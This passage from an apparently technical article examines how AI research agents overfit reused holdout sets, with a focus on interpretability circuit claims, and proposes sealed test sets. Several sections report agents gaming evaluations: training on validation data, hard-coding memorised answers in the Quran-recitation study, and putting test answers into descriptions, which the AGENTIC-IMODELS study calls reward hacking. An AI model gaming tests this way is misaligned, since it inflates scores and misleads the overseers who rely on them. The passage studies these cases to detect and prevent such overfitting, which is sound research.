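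An agent that can see the holdout prompts, but not their results, can inflate its score even further. It changes its prediction for one pair at a time and checks whether the score rises or falls by one. After 200 changes it has recovered every result and can submit a perfect set of predictions. Feldman and colleagues cite more efficient schemes that need only about n/log n queries for n pairs.

Tests with only two possible outcomes are the easiest to exploit. Feldman and colleagues proved that with m possible answers, an analyst who starts with no knowledge needs at least on the order of m times as many queries to gain the same advantage, as long as the number of queries is small relative to n/m, where n is the number of test examples. They also attacked a copy of the ImageNet benchmark with 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes. Even with help from a good existing model, their best attack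 raised the score by only about 3% with 5,000 queries. So a circuit claim that predicts which token the model will produce, out of many plausible ones, should be harder to overfit than one that predicts only "flip" or "no flip".

### Keeping every edit that raises the score

An interpretability agent is unlikely to submit random rules and combine them by vote. But if it keeps every small edit that raises its score, it also accumulates gains that are due to chance.

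Suppose the agent edits the claim that scored 141, and each edit, such as adding a head, changes nine of the 200 predictions. If an edit corrects as many errors as it introduces on average, the true rate stays at 70%. On the holdout set, each of the nine changes is equally likely to gain or lose a correct prediction, so half the edits will raise the score, by an average of 2.5 predictions. The agent keeps these edits and undoes the rest, which gains it about 1.2 correct predictions per attempt. As long as the edits affect different pairs, the agent needs seven or eight attempts to get from 141 to 150, and keeps about four of the edits.

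The Bonferroni correction doesn't prevent this. If each edit changes five predictions, the agent gains about 0.9 per attempt and reaches the corrected mark of 159 after about 19 attempts. Counting the original claim, that makes 20 queries, the number we set the mark for. The correction was meant to keep the risk of a lucky pass below 5%, but the risk is now about 50%.

The score still inflates even though successive claims are similar, because each claim builds on the last. After ten kept edits of five predictions each, the claim differs from the original on 50 pairs, and the agent kept each edit because it happened to fit the holdout set. In a list written in advance, 20 near-copies had a best score of only 72%, because each differed from the others on just a few pairs.

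*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, a 2016 paper, describes a close statistical counterpart. It simulates a participant who builds a regression model step by step from features that improved the leaderboard score. The responses were randomly permuted, so no feature had any real connection with them. In one example, the procedure selected ten features that all matched the responses by chance, and the resulting model strongly overfitted the leaderboard data. The overfitting occurred even though the leaderboard released a new score only when it beat the previous best by a certain margin.

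Some real edits improve the claim, and these edits are more likely than neutral ones to raise the score and be kept. The agent's final claim may then be better than its first one and still have an inflated score.

### Freedman's paradox

Statisticians knew about this problem long before AI agents existed. In 1983, David Freedman simulated a common way of building a regression model, which predicts one quantity from many others. He kept the variables that had a statistically significant relationship with the outcome, then fitted a new model to the same data using only those variables. Dwork and colleagues recount that the second model showed significant relationships although none existed. Its significance tests were valid only for variables chosen in advance, but Freedman had chosen these using the same data. The result became known as Freedman's paradox.

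Freedman used the same data for both steps, so one might hope that a separate holdout set would solve the problem. Dwork and colleagues tested this in 2015 with a simulation. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 variables of pure noise and a label chosen by coin toss. No classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. Their simulated analyst then worked as follows:

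1. Measure the correlation of each variable with the label, on the training set and again on the holdout set.
2. Keep a variable only if the two correlations have the same sign and each is at least one standard deviation from zero.
3. From these, take the variables with the strongest correlations on the training set and let them vote on the label, each in the direction of its correlation.
4. Measure the accuracy of the vote on the holdout set.

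With 500 variables, the reported accuracy was over 63% on both the training and holdout sets, with a standard deviation below half a percentage point over 100 repetitions. On a fresh set of 10,000 examples, accuracy was about 50%.

The arithmetic of the majority vote explains this figure. A noise variable has about a 32% chance of passing the threshold on one set, but to be kept it must pass on both sets with the same sign. The chance of that is about 5%, so roughly 500 of the 10,000 variables are kept by luck. Because these variables all exceed one standard deviation, their average correlation on the holdout set is about 1.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.8 when the analyst keeps every variable. The expected accuracy is therefore Φ(1.5 × √(500/10,000)), or about 63%.

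This analyst was fairly careful. It confirmed every variable on data that had played no part in finding it, and if it had stopped there, the holdout set would have done its job. The mistake was to use the same holdout set again to test the finished classifier. Cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data into different training and test parts, would not have helped, Dwork and colleagues write, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the variables and to judge the result. (The same paper proposes Thresholdout, a way of answering queries that prevented the overfitting in this simulation.)

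An agent could easily make the same mistake with a circuit. It might use the discovery set to find heads that seem to matter, test each one on the holdout set, drop those that fail, and then report the score of the remaining heads on the same holdout set. Each step looks like good practice, and a reader who saw only the final score would have no reason to doubt it.

An agent can overfit the holdout set without intending to deceive anyone. It doesn't need to know which holdout pairs it got right, or even that it is reusing data. It only has to prefer changes that raised its score, which is what we normally want an agent to do. Feldman and colleagues note that their best general attack combines its queries by essentially the same rule as AdaBoost, a standard method for building one accurate classifier out of many weak ones. Telling an agent to be honest is therefore not enough to prevent adaptive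 overfitting, because its final score will be too high even if it reports that score accurately.

However, an accidental attack is usually less efficient than a deliberate one. Feldman and colleagues consider it unlikely that a well-intentioned researcher would find by accident the more sophisticated attacks they needed for ImageNet, and Rogers and colleagues expect worst-case bounds to be extremely pessimistic for ordinary work. The formulas above describe how large the inflation can become, but real reuse often inflates scores less.

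### Limits that apply to every way of answering

In all these examples, the agent receives exact scores from the holdout set. Whoever controls the holdout set could instead add random noise to the scores or round them heavily, which allows many more adaptive queries. But computer scientists have proved a limit on what any method can achieve.

The proofs treat testing as a game between an analyst and an oracle that holds n random examples from some distribution. In each query, the analyst asks what share of the whole distribution has a certain property, such as "the claim predicts this pair correctly". The oracle may compute its answers by any method, but they must be close to the true share for the whole distribution, not just for its n examples.

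In *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved that no computationally efficient oracle can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive queries from n samples. When the analyst fixes its queries in advance, simple averages stay accurate for a number of queries almost exponential in n. In *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered the limit for adaptive queries to about n². Efficient methods that add noise can already answer roughly n² queries, so this limit can't fall much further.

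Both results assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Both results also require the number of yes-or-no attributes per example to grow faster than the logarithm of n. With fewer attributes, the oracle's examples would soon cover nearly every possible case, and its averages would be accurate for any query. If the number of attributes is much larger, on the order of n², Steinke and Ullman's limit applies even to an oracle with unlimited computing power, and it no longer depends on one-way functions.

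In both proofs, the analyst uses the answers to work out which examples the oracle holds. The technique comes from tracing pirated films, where each customer's copy has slightly different hidden marks, so that an illegal copy can be traced to its source. The oracle's answers can likewise be traced to the examples used to compute them. Hardt and Ullman's analyst identifies the examples one at a time, using about n² queries for each, while Steinke and Ullman's identifies all of them with about n² queries in total. The analyst then asks about a property that is much more common among those examples than in the distribution. It also encrypts its queries so that the oracle can read them only for the examples it holds and can't learn anything about the rest of the distribution from them.

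One objection is that this analyst has an unfair advantage, because it chooses the distribution and so knows everything about it, which leaves it no reason to ask queries. In *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023) therefore had one algorithm choose the distribution and another, which receives no information from the first, ask the queries. They proved that about n² queries are still enough to make every efficient oracle fail. Their proof needs a stronger assumption, that public-key cryptography is possible, and they showed that any efficient attack with the same structure as the known ones needs it too. It is still unknown whether an oracle with unlimited computing power could do better in this model.

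The noise is also essential in the worst case. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, proved that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any oracle without random noise err by more than ten percentage points within about n log n queries. Against an analyst with ordinary computing power, an oracle doesn't need true randomness, because it can extract a few random bits from its own examples and expand them into noise that the analyst can't predict. This again allows about n² queries, assuming that secure generators of such noise exist.

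The theorems describe how the limit on queries grows with n but leave out constant factors, which can be large, so the n² figure of 40,000 for 200 prompt pairs can't be taken as a safe number of queries. The theorems also cover every query an analyst could invent, including encrypted ones. An interpretability agent asks a much narrower range of questions, about which heads matter and what they do, and has no reason to hide them. The theorems therefore don't predict that such an agent will overfit after a certain number of tests, though they do rule out any efficient method that would keep a fixed holdout set accurate for unlimited adaptive queries of every kind.

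## How much research agents overfit in practice

The worst-case results describe an analyst who overfits deliberately or happens to act like one who does. Measuring how much ordinary researchers and agents overfit requires comparing their scores on a reused holdout set with their scores on data that gave them no feedback. No published experiment appears to do this for circuit claims made by agents. The measurements below come from image recognition, machine-learning competitions and agents that write or train other software, so they apply to circuits only by analogy.

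### Image benchmarks and Kaggle competitions

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers against the same two public test sets, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in 10 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, with the same image sources and labelling instructions. They then ran existing classifiers on the new images.

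Every classifier lost accuracy on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance can't explain the ImageNet drop, because 10,000 new images are enough to measure a classifier's accuracy to within about one point. The cause could have been adaptive overfitting or harder images. To tell which, Recht and colleagues compared weaker classifiers with stronger ones, which mostly came from more years of tuning. If the tuning had only fitted the old images, gains on the old test set would have shrunk on the new one. Instead, each extra point on the old test set came with 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed.

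Harder images are the more likely cause of the drop in accuracy. When Recht and colleagues built another ImageNet test set from the images that labellers had most often picked as examples of their class, average accuracy was about 2 percentage points higher than on the original test set, instead of 12 points lower. However, they note that they can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every classifier's accuracy on new images by about the same amount.

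Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison. It usually splits each test set at random into a public part, which gives contestants a score after every submission, and a private part, which decides the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In 29 of the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, the average difference was within about two percentage points, and the private score was as likely to be higher as the public one. They found some signs of overfitting among the top 10% of submissions, where we would expect it most, but the effect was typically below one percentage point.

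The five exceptions are more relevant to circuits. In one, the public and private parts contained different kinds of data. The other four had small test sets. One had 90 public examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these as adaptive overfitting, because scores on so few examples are noisy, but they suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. A holdout set of 200 prompt pairs is far below that. If the pairs all fill in the same handful of sentence templates, they may provide even less evidence, like the 4,000 recordings from seven people.

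Automated searches can also overfit. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed many runs of programs that tune a model's settings against validation data. They found no overfitting to the validation data in about 60% of runs. In the rest it was usually mild, but sometimes the program chose settings that did worse on new data than the defaults. Scoring each setting on many different splits of the data, rather than on one holdout set, greatly reduced the overfitting.

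### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation is that researchers keep testing similar models, whose scores tend to be too high or too low together, as with similar circuit claims. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that any two were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been unrelated. Without this similarity, 50,000 images would be enough to measure the accuracy of roughly 257,000 classifiers chosen in advance to within one point. The similarity raises that number about fourfold. It protects less against overfitting when an agent keeps every edit that raises its score by chance.

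Overfitting is also harder when there are many possible answers, but Feldman and colleagues suggest counting only the labels that are still plausible given everything the analyst knows. By that count, an IOI prompt has two plausible answers, the two names, even though GPT-2 small chooses from about 50,000 tokens. Circuit tests of this kind therefore get little of the protection that ImageNet's 1,000 classes provide.

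Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, looked instead at how analysts use what they have learned. They model an analyst as a memory that changes after every answer and determines the next query. In a "progressive" analyst, the influence of old answers fades by a constant factor each round. A "conservative" analyst gives less and less weight to new answers. For both, the data holder can answer queries so that the error grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of queries, almost as slowly as if the analyst had fixed them all in advance. If the progressive analyst forgets very slowly, the guarantee weakens to the ordinary one for adaptive queries.

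Forgetting earlier results may protect people from overfitting, but a language-model agent can log every result and reread any of them. The agents in the next experiment kept such logs and still did not overfit.

### Explorer, compressor and reproducer

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, propose that successful research strategies are short. If someone can describe a strategy in a few words, those words can't contain much information about a particular test set. Agents make this idea testable, because a fresh copy of an agent knows nothing about an earlier run except what its prompt tells it. The experiment used Claude Opus in three roles:

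1. The explorer edits a training script, trains a model, gets its score on a validation set and keeps the change if the score improved. It repeats this for up to several hundred rounds. It can't see the validation examples themselves.
2. The compressor reads the explorer's logs and best code, then describes the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens.
3. The reproducer receives this message and the training data, but no validation data, code or logs. It writes its own script and trains a model.

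The validation set here is a holdout set as defined in the earlier sections, since the explorer queries it repeatedly. Bertran and colleagues, who used eight tasks, also kept a second set that no agent could query, which gives a good estimate of the true score.

| Task | Validation examples | Results reproduced from 32 tokens | Validation examples in the later stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 | 5,000 |
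| Classifying synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 | 1,000 |
| Judging the sentiment of sentences | 20,000 | 4 of 4 | 5,000 |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 images | 5,000 | 7 of 8 | 200 |
| Classifying ImageNet images | 25,000 | 5 of 7 | 500 |
| Generating images | 5,000 | 5 of 5 | 5,000 |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 | 5,000 |
| Language modelling | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 | 5 million tokens |

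On all eight tasks, the explorer's validation score stayed close to its score on the unseen set throughout the run, so hundreds of adaptive queries produced no visible overfitting.

The messages also contained most of what the explorer had found. Each time an explorer reached a new best score, Bertran and colleagues recorded a checkpoint and asked a reproducer to match it. With 32-token messages, reproducers succeeded at 38 of 41 checkpoints. With a blank message, they did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt. One explorer had made about 30 non-standard choices in designing a language model. Reproducers could still match its result from a 16-token message, and did much worse only at 8 tokens, when the message no longer had room for details such as the batch size.

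In a separate test, the explorer learned only whether each new model had beaten its previous best, which is one bit of information per query. On every task, it did as well on unseen data as an explorer that saw full scores, or slightly better. Bertran and colleagues suggest that agents often choose between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to detect without exact scores.

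The comparison with unseen data is the strongest part of this evidence. The reproduction test is more lenient because it fails only if the explorer's score is more than 5% better in relative terms, so a reproducer with 90% accuracy would pass against an explorer with 94%. The mathematical guarantee is weaker still. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁶⁰ possible 32-token messages, and the union bound gives a margin of 19 percentage points for 5,000 examples and 6 for 50,000. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, since a compressor would never write most of those messages. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

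### When the same agents overfit

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make their agents overfit. They told the explorer that its sole objective was to maximise validation performance, and let it open the validation examples and labels. On five tasks they also shrank the validation set, and on two of these they added wrong labels that an agent could gain from memorising. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was now more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. On every task, agents discovered that they could train directly on the validation examples.

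To test for overfitting, a compressor described the explorer's strategy at each checkpoint in 128 tokens, and a fresh agent, the reproducer, tried to match the result without any validation data. The test flagged a checkpoint if the explorer's validation result was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. It caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. Thousands of memorised validation examples can't fit in 128 tokens, so the reproducer gets only the part of the strategy that works on new data.

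Some of the false alarms may have been correct, because the 10% rule counts a checkpoint with an 8% gap as honest even though its score was inflated. A more serious limitation is that the stress test only shows that a fresh agent can detect training on the test data, which is much cruder than adaptive overfitting through repeated scores. The test also changed several conditions at once, so it doesn't show whether the instructions, the access or the smaller sets had the largest effect.

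*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) studied a case closer to an agent that sees per-prompt results. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each made three attempts at writing a program that uses an error-filled transcript to identify which verses of the Quran someone has recited. The agents tested their programs on the same 258 recordings every time, and a report on the failures listed the correct verses.

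All six attempts arrived at the same general algorithm. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, while Codex continued and reached an error about ten times lower. Much of this gain came from memorised answers. The final Codex programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. One Codex program linked a particular garbled transcript directly to its verse. The instructions did not forbid memorising.

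For a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues set aside 107 recordings, told the agents about them, removed the correct answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from each other. The memorised verse numbers disappeared. On the main measures, Codex's programs then made fewer errors on the unseen recordings than Claude's (0.085 against 0.121). Codex could evidently write a general solution, but in the first study it had also used the answers it was given. We can't tell which of the four changes mattered most. Because the two agents differed, Bertran and colleagues' results, which come from Claude alone, may not apply to other agents.

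A disappointing result on new data can have causes other than overfitting. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) built agents that enter past Kaggle competitions. Earlier researchers had found that such agents did worse on the final test if they searched for too long, and blamed overfitting. But those agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. When the *AIRA2* team copied this setup, their agents' average percentile rank stayed flat, at 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. When a separate program scored every attempt on the same hidden data, the average rank rose from 71.8 to 76.0.

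Hambardzumyan and colleagues got similar results whether they picked the final entry using the data that had guided the search or data the search had not used. If the search had overfitted the first set, selecting with the second should have produced clearly better entries. They therefore attribute the earlier decline to noise, such as lucky splits and bugs in the agents' scoring code, though they expect that real overfitting could appear with more computing power. An interpretability agent that writes its own tests and scoring code, as HYVE does, could have the same problems without reusing any holdout data.

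### A fresh-agent test for circuit claims

The reproduction test needs no new data, which makes it attractive for circuit research. It could work like this:

1. The agent finishes its circuit claim after querying the 200 holdout pairs as often as it likes.
2. A compressor sums up the claim in a fixed number of tokens.
3. A fresh agent receives the summary, the discovery set and the model under study, but not the holdout set or any record of the earlier work. It writes out a full claim.
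4. A separate program scores both claims on the 200 pairs. If the original does much better, its score probably depended on details of those pairs.

This would catch an agent that had fitted a weighted sum of 768 activations to the holdout results, because the summary would be too short to hold the weights. It would also catch an agent that relied on a long list of exceptions for individual prompts.

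But it could easily miss the harbour exception. An agent that picks three lucky words out of 120 is choosing among about 281,000 combinations, so its choice takes only about 18 bits to specify. The summary can state that the heads do the opposite for those three words, and the fresh agent would copy the exceptions and get the same inflated score. The gain would also carry over for a claim that got nine correct predictions from four lucky edits, since naming a few heads takes little space. In the stress test, the explorer's advantage disappeared because the reproducer had no validation data to train on. A circuit claim makes its predictions directly, so an exception raises the score of any agent that reads it.

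A stricter version would ask the fresh agent to check each part of the summary and drop whatever fails. If the agent wrote 20 new prompts that mention harbours, the exception would be right on only about six. Bertran and colleagues didn't test this version, and their reproducers were told not to search for improvements. Researchers would also need to run a fresh agent with a blank summary, because a model that remembers a published circuit could reproduce the claim without the summary.

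The small holdout set also causes false alarms. Suppose the original claim gets 150 pairs right, and the fresh agent's claim is equally good in general but makes a different prediction on 40 of the 200 pairs. A lead of eight pairs is enough to trigger an alarm at the 5% threshold, and the original will lead by at least that much about 13% of the time by chance. With 5,000 pairs, chance would almost never trigger an alarm.

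### Would circuit claims overfit more or less?

The best reason to expect little overfitting is that circuit claims are usually simple enough to state briefly. The core of the IOI circuit, for example, fits in one sentence. Most of a claim can also come from the discovery set, and only the choices the agent makes in response to holdout results can overfit the holdout set. Some of these choices will be easy. If ablating a head greatly reduces accuracy, a chance difference of a few points won't change the agent's conclusion about whether the head matters.

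However, a claim that looks short to a reader can still contain a lot of information relative to a holdout of 200 prompt pairs. Picking 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and assigning each one of seven roles takes about 168 bits. If all these choices depended on holdout results, the union bound would require about 24,000 pairs to keep the score within five points of the truth. With 200 pairs, the margin is already 15 points for a choice among just 200 possible claims. A score on 200 pairs also has five times the random error of a score on 5,000 examples, the size of the smallest validation sets in Bertran and colleagues' main experiments.

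Training also helps protect against overfitting in those experiments, and circuit claims have no equivalent protection. An explorer that sees only scores can change a model's predictions only by changing how the model learns from the training data, so it can't easily correct the model's prediction for one particular validation image. Recht and colleagues similarly suggest that the lack of overfitting on ImageNet may be because the usual training methods produce only a limited range of models. An interpretability agent, by contrast, can change three predictions and no others by adding a condition to its claim. It can also make more attempts, since patching 200 prompts in a small model usually takes seconds, whereas most training runs in Bertran and colleagues' experiments had a limit of five to ten minutes.

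The closest evidence from interpretability research concerns a different kind of model. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex to invent statistical models that predict a number from a table of data and are easy for a language model to understand. Each model prints a description of itself. The researchers measured how clear the description was by having GPT-4o read it and answer questions, such as what the model would predict for a given input. The agents could see 43 of these tests while they worked, and the researchers kept another 157 for later.

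Some of the models did well on the 43 tests and much worse on the 157. When Singh and colleagues inspected these models, they found that many of the descriptions contained answers to the 43 tests, although the instructions prohibited this. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure. It was most common with Codex at its highest effort setting. Among the remaining models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.65, so most of the improvement seems to have been real, although excluding the models with the largest drops raises the correlation. Singh and colleagues suggest hiding the questions and answers from the agent in future.

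Like an interpretability agent, these agents had to write an explanation that would pass a set of tests, and some of them tailored it to those particular tests. But they were not explaining circuits, and the ones that tailored their explanations did so by copying visible answers rather than by learning from repeated scores.

The amount of overfitting probably depends more on the test than on the subject. If an agent receives only a total score on several thousand prompt pairs, the experiments of Bertran and colleagues are a good reason to expect little overfitting. If it sees the result for each of 200 pairs, the Quran and AGENTIC-IMODELS experiments are probably the better guide.

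Researchers could measure this overfitting directly with fairly few resources. They could let agents query a holdout set of 200 pairs many times. Some agents would receive only a pass or fail, some a score, and others per-prompt results. Researchers could then test the agents' final claims on several thousand new pairs of the same kind. With 40 runs for each form of feedback, each with its own random holdout set, they could estimate the average gap between holdout and new-pair scores to within about one point.

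Researchers measuring overfitting should subtract the score on fresh data from the holdout score and keep the sign, so that positive and negative errors cancel out. *FML-bench* (2026), a study of AI research agents, defines this signed gap but also reports its absolute size. With 200 pairs, the average absolute gap would be about 2.6 points even if no agent had overfitted.

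## Sealed test sets and fresh prompts

An experiment like that would measure adaptive overfitting after it had happened. To prevent it, researchers can set aside a sealed test set, which the agent can never query and which they use only after the claim is final. The test results can't have influenced the claim, so the score is unbiased no matter how often the agent queried other data.

### Opening the set once

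The procedure has five steps:

1. Split. Before the agent starts, the researcher divides the data into a discovery set and a sealed set, and stores the sealed set where the agent can't read it.
2. Freeze. When the agent has finished, the researcher fixes the wording of the claim, the rule that turns it into predictions, the method of scoring and the pass mark. (A hashed commitment can later prove that nobody changed them.)
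3. Open. A separate program scores the claim on the sealed set, once.
4. Report. The researcher publishes the score and its margin of error, whether or not the claim passed.
5. Retire. The agent may now study the opened set like any other discovery data, but its next claim needs a new sealed set.

The agent can still have an ordinary holdout set to query while it works. Bayat Makou split prompts three ways in a similar setup with an automatic discovery method. Of every 1,500 prompts, Bayat Makou used 1,050 to find circuits, 225 to choose how heavily to prune them, and the last 225 only to test the finished circuits.

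Step 2 needs the most care. A claim such as "these heads carry the repeated name" doesn't specify what should happen on every prompt pair, and a researcher who has already seen the results will tend to choose the interpretation that favors the claim. It is safer to freeze a program that outputs a prediction for each pair. The researcher should run that program on the discovery set before opening the sealed set. Agents often write faulty code, as HYVE did, and if the program crashes partway through the sealed data, someone may have to look at that data to fix it.

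Hoeffding's inequality gives the size of the set. To keep the score of one claim within ε of its true rate with 95% confidence, we need

n = ln(40) / 2ε²

For a margin of five percentage points, this is about 740 pairs. That number is conservative because the inequality holds for any true rate. If we already know the rate is near 70%, about 320 pairs are enough.

With 740 pairs, a pass mark of 75% means 555 correct predictions. A claim with a true accuracy of 70% would pass by luck about 0.2% of the time, compared with 7% on 200 pairs. A claim with a true accuracy of 80% would almost never fail.

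### Shared templates

The 740 pairs must be independent, and prompts for circuit research rarely are. Researchers usually write a few sentence templates and fill in different names, places and objects. If a claim is wrong about one sentence with a certain template, it is more likely to be wrong about the others too. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it by calculating how many independent observations the sample is worth:

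effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of pairs per template, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two pairs from the same template. If the 200 pairs come from 10 templates, with m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, they provide as much information as 200/2.9, or about 69, independent pairs.

Even a correlation of 0.1 means that a claim that is right 70% of the time overall will typically be about 14 points above or below that rate on any one template. It might be right on 84% of pairs from one template and 56% from another. With only 69 effective pairs, such a claim would pass a 75% threshold nearly one time in five.

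| Templates | Pairs per template | Total pairs | Worth this many independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 69 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 96 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 143 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 108 | 20 | 2,160 | 745 |

Adding pairs to the same 10 templates hardly helps, because at this correlation they can never provide more information than 100 independent pairs. New templates help far more, and a language model can write them easily. The researcher can estimate the correlation from the discovery set before deciding how many templates to use.

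The correction applies when the claim is about sentences of this kind in general and the templates are a sample of them. It isn't needed for a claim about only these 10 templates, but few circuit claims are that narrow.

### What to hold out

If the researcher splits the pairs at random, every template appears in both sets. The sealed score then shows only whether the claim holds for new names and objects in templates already used. To support a broader claim, the researcher has to hold out whole templates, and perhaps also types of intervention, metrics or models.

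Rai and colleagues provide the best evidence for holding out templates. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. They then compared pairs of versions by testing each version's circuit on the other's prompts. A circuit failed to transfer if it was less faithful on those prompts than the other version's own circuit, by more than chance would explain. Both circuits transferred in the 43 comparisons mentioned earlier, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. None of the seven comparisons for the IOI task in GPT-2 small succeeded in both directions.

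Because many transfers worked in only one direction, the result of a sealed test can depend on which version the agent studied and which one the researcher sealed. Sealing several versions and reporting a score for each is therefore better, since an average could hide a complete failure on one of them. The choice of version did not matter for sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated pattern, as all nine comparisons succeeded in both directions.

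Bayat Makou changed only how common the words were. The task was to copy a word that had followed the same five words earlier in the prompt, and the models were five sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models. In the largest of them, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Yet the circuits performed the same computation, as mentioned earlier. The circuits from rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others, which probably explains why they transferred better. So a drop on held-out prompts shows that the circuit is incomplete for those prompts, but not necessarily that the model uses a different mechanism there. (Size can't explain the failures that Rai and colleagues found, because they compared circuits that each kept 5% of the model's connections.)

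Testing with a held-out type of intervention can also change the conclusion. In the same study, connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band improved accuracy on that band by two to three percentage points more than on others. This advantage was statistically significant when the rest of the model received activations from a different prompt. It was not significant when the rest received average activations, and it almost disappeared when they were set to zero. An agent that had used only the first method might have claimed that the model has special connections for rare words. However, zeroing reduced the larger models to near chance, where any advantage would be hard to see. A researcher should therefore hold out an intervention for which the claim makes a clear prediction, such as patching from a prompt with the names in a different order.

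The choice of metric can matter even more. A circuit is a list of connections, but researchers often test it by keeping every outgoing connection of each component in it, including connections that aren't on the list. Bayat Makou compared this lenient test with one that kept only the listed connections. Accuracy for the core shared by the circuits of all frequency bands was 22 percentage points higher under the lenient test in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest. If the researcher chooses the metric after seeing the results, a very incomplete circuit can look almost perfect. The researcher should fix the main metric in advance, and can keep a stricter one for the sealed test so that the agent can't tune its claim to it.

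Testing a claim on held-out models makes sense only if the claim extends to them. A claim about heads in GPT-2 small does not apply to another model, whose heads are different. But an agent may claim that other models solve the task in the same way, or its developers may claim that its method works in general. Such generalizations can be risky. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team's discovery method produced circuits for the IOI task that matched GPT-2 small almost perfectly, with an average distance of 0.02, where 0 is a perfect match. For the same task in Qwen-2.5, the distance was 0.57, not much better than the 0.72 of random circuits.

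### Passing a sealed faithfulness test

A sealed test protects the score from overfitting, but the score may still measure the wrong thing. Faithfulness has at least two such weaknesses, and more sealed data doesn't reduce either of them.

A faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues ran a standard circuit discovery method on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, using a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. This produced a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on the addition problems and 0.70 on the box questions. Circuits found for each task alone did about as well on their own task but failed on the other. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on the addition problems. A false claim that the model uses one mechanism for the whole mixture would pass a sealed faithfulness test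 drawn from that mixture.

Faithfulness can also rank the worse of two equal-sized circuits higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* measured how often this happens in four tasks with published circuits, including IOI and greater-than. The researchers ran each of four automatic discovery methods 30 times per task and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 validation prompts. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model (or, for greater-than, a valid year). Depending on the method, the more faithful circuit did worse on this second measure in 13.2% to 24.4% of comparisons.

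Most of these reversals were small. The more faithful circuit was worse by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average. With 100 prompts, one point is a single prompt, so some of the reversals are probably due to chance. The choice of ablation can make the problem much worse. Among edited copies of the published greater-than circuit, the reversal rate was 4.4% when activations from other prompts replaced the missing signals, but 53.4% when zeros replaced them. In the reversals with zeros, the preferred circuit was worse by 26 points on average.

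The researchers attribute the reversals to ablation, which replaces the signals that a circuit's components receive from the rest of the model. These replacements may affect one circuit more than another. To test this, the researchers took 100 reversals that had appeared on both sets of prompts and restored some of the original signals to both circuits. In 96 cases, the circuit that matched the model's answers better then scored higher on faithfulness.

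The search for these repairs also provides a rare example of circuit findings failing on held-out prompts. For each case, the researchers tried ten random sets of signals at each of five sizes on the validation prompts, then checked any success on the other 100 prompts. When they restored 80% of the signal groups, every case that worked on the validation prompts also worked on the other 100. When they restored only 5%, they found a repair in 72 cases, but in 12 of those, or one in six, no repair worked on the other 100. The search was random, so these failures reflect ordinary selection rather than adaptive overfitting.

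As the paper acknowledges, a circuit can give the same answers as the model without being the mechanism the model uses. The comparison therefore shows only that faithfulness conflicts with another reasonable measure, not that it favors the wrong mechanism. Adding more faithfulness scores would not eliminate the conflict, because three common versions all rated the worse circuit as more faithful in about 8% of comparisons.

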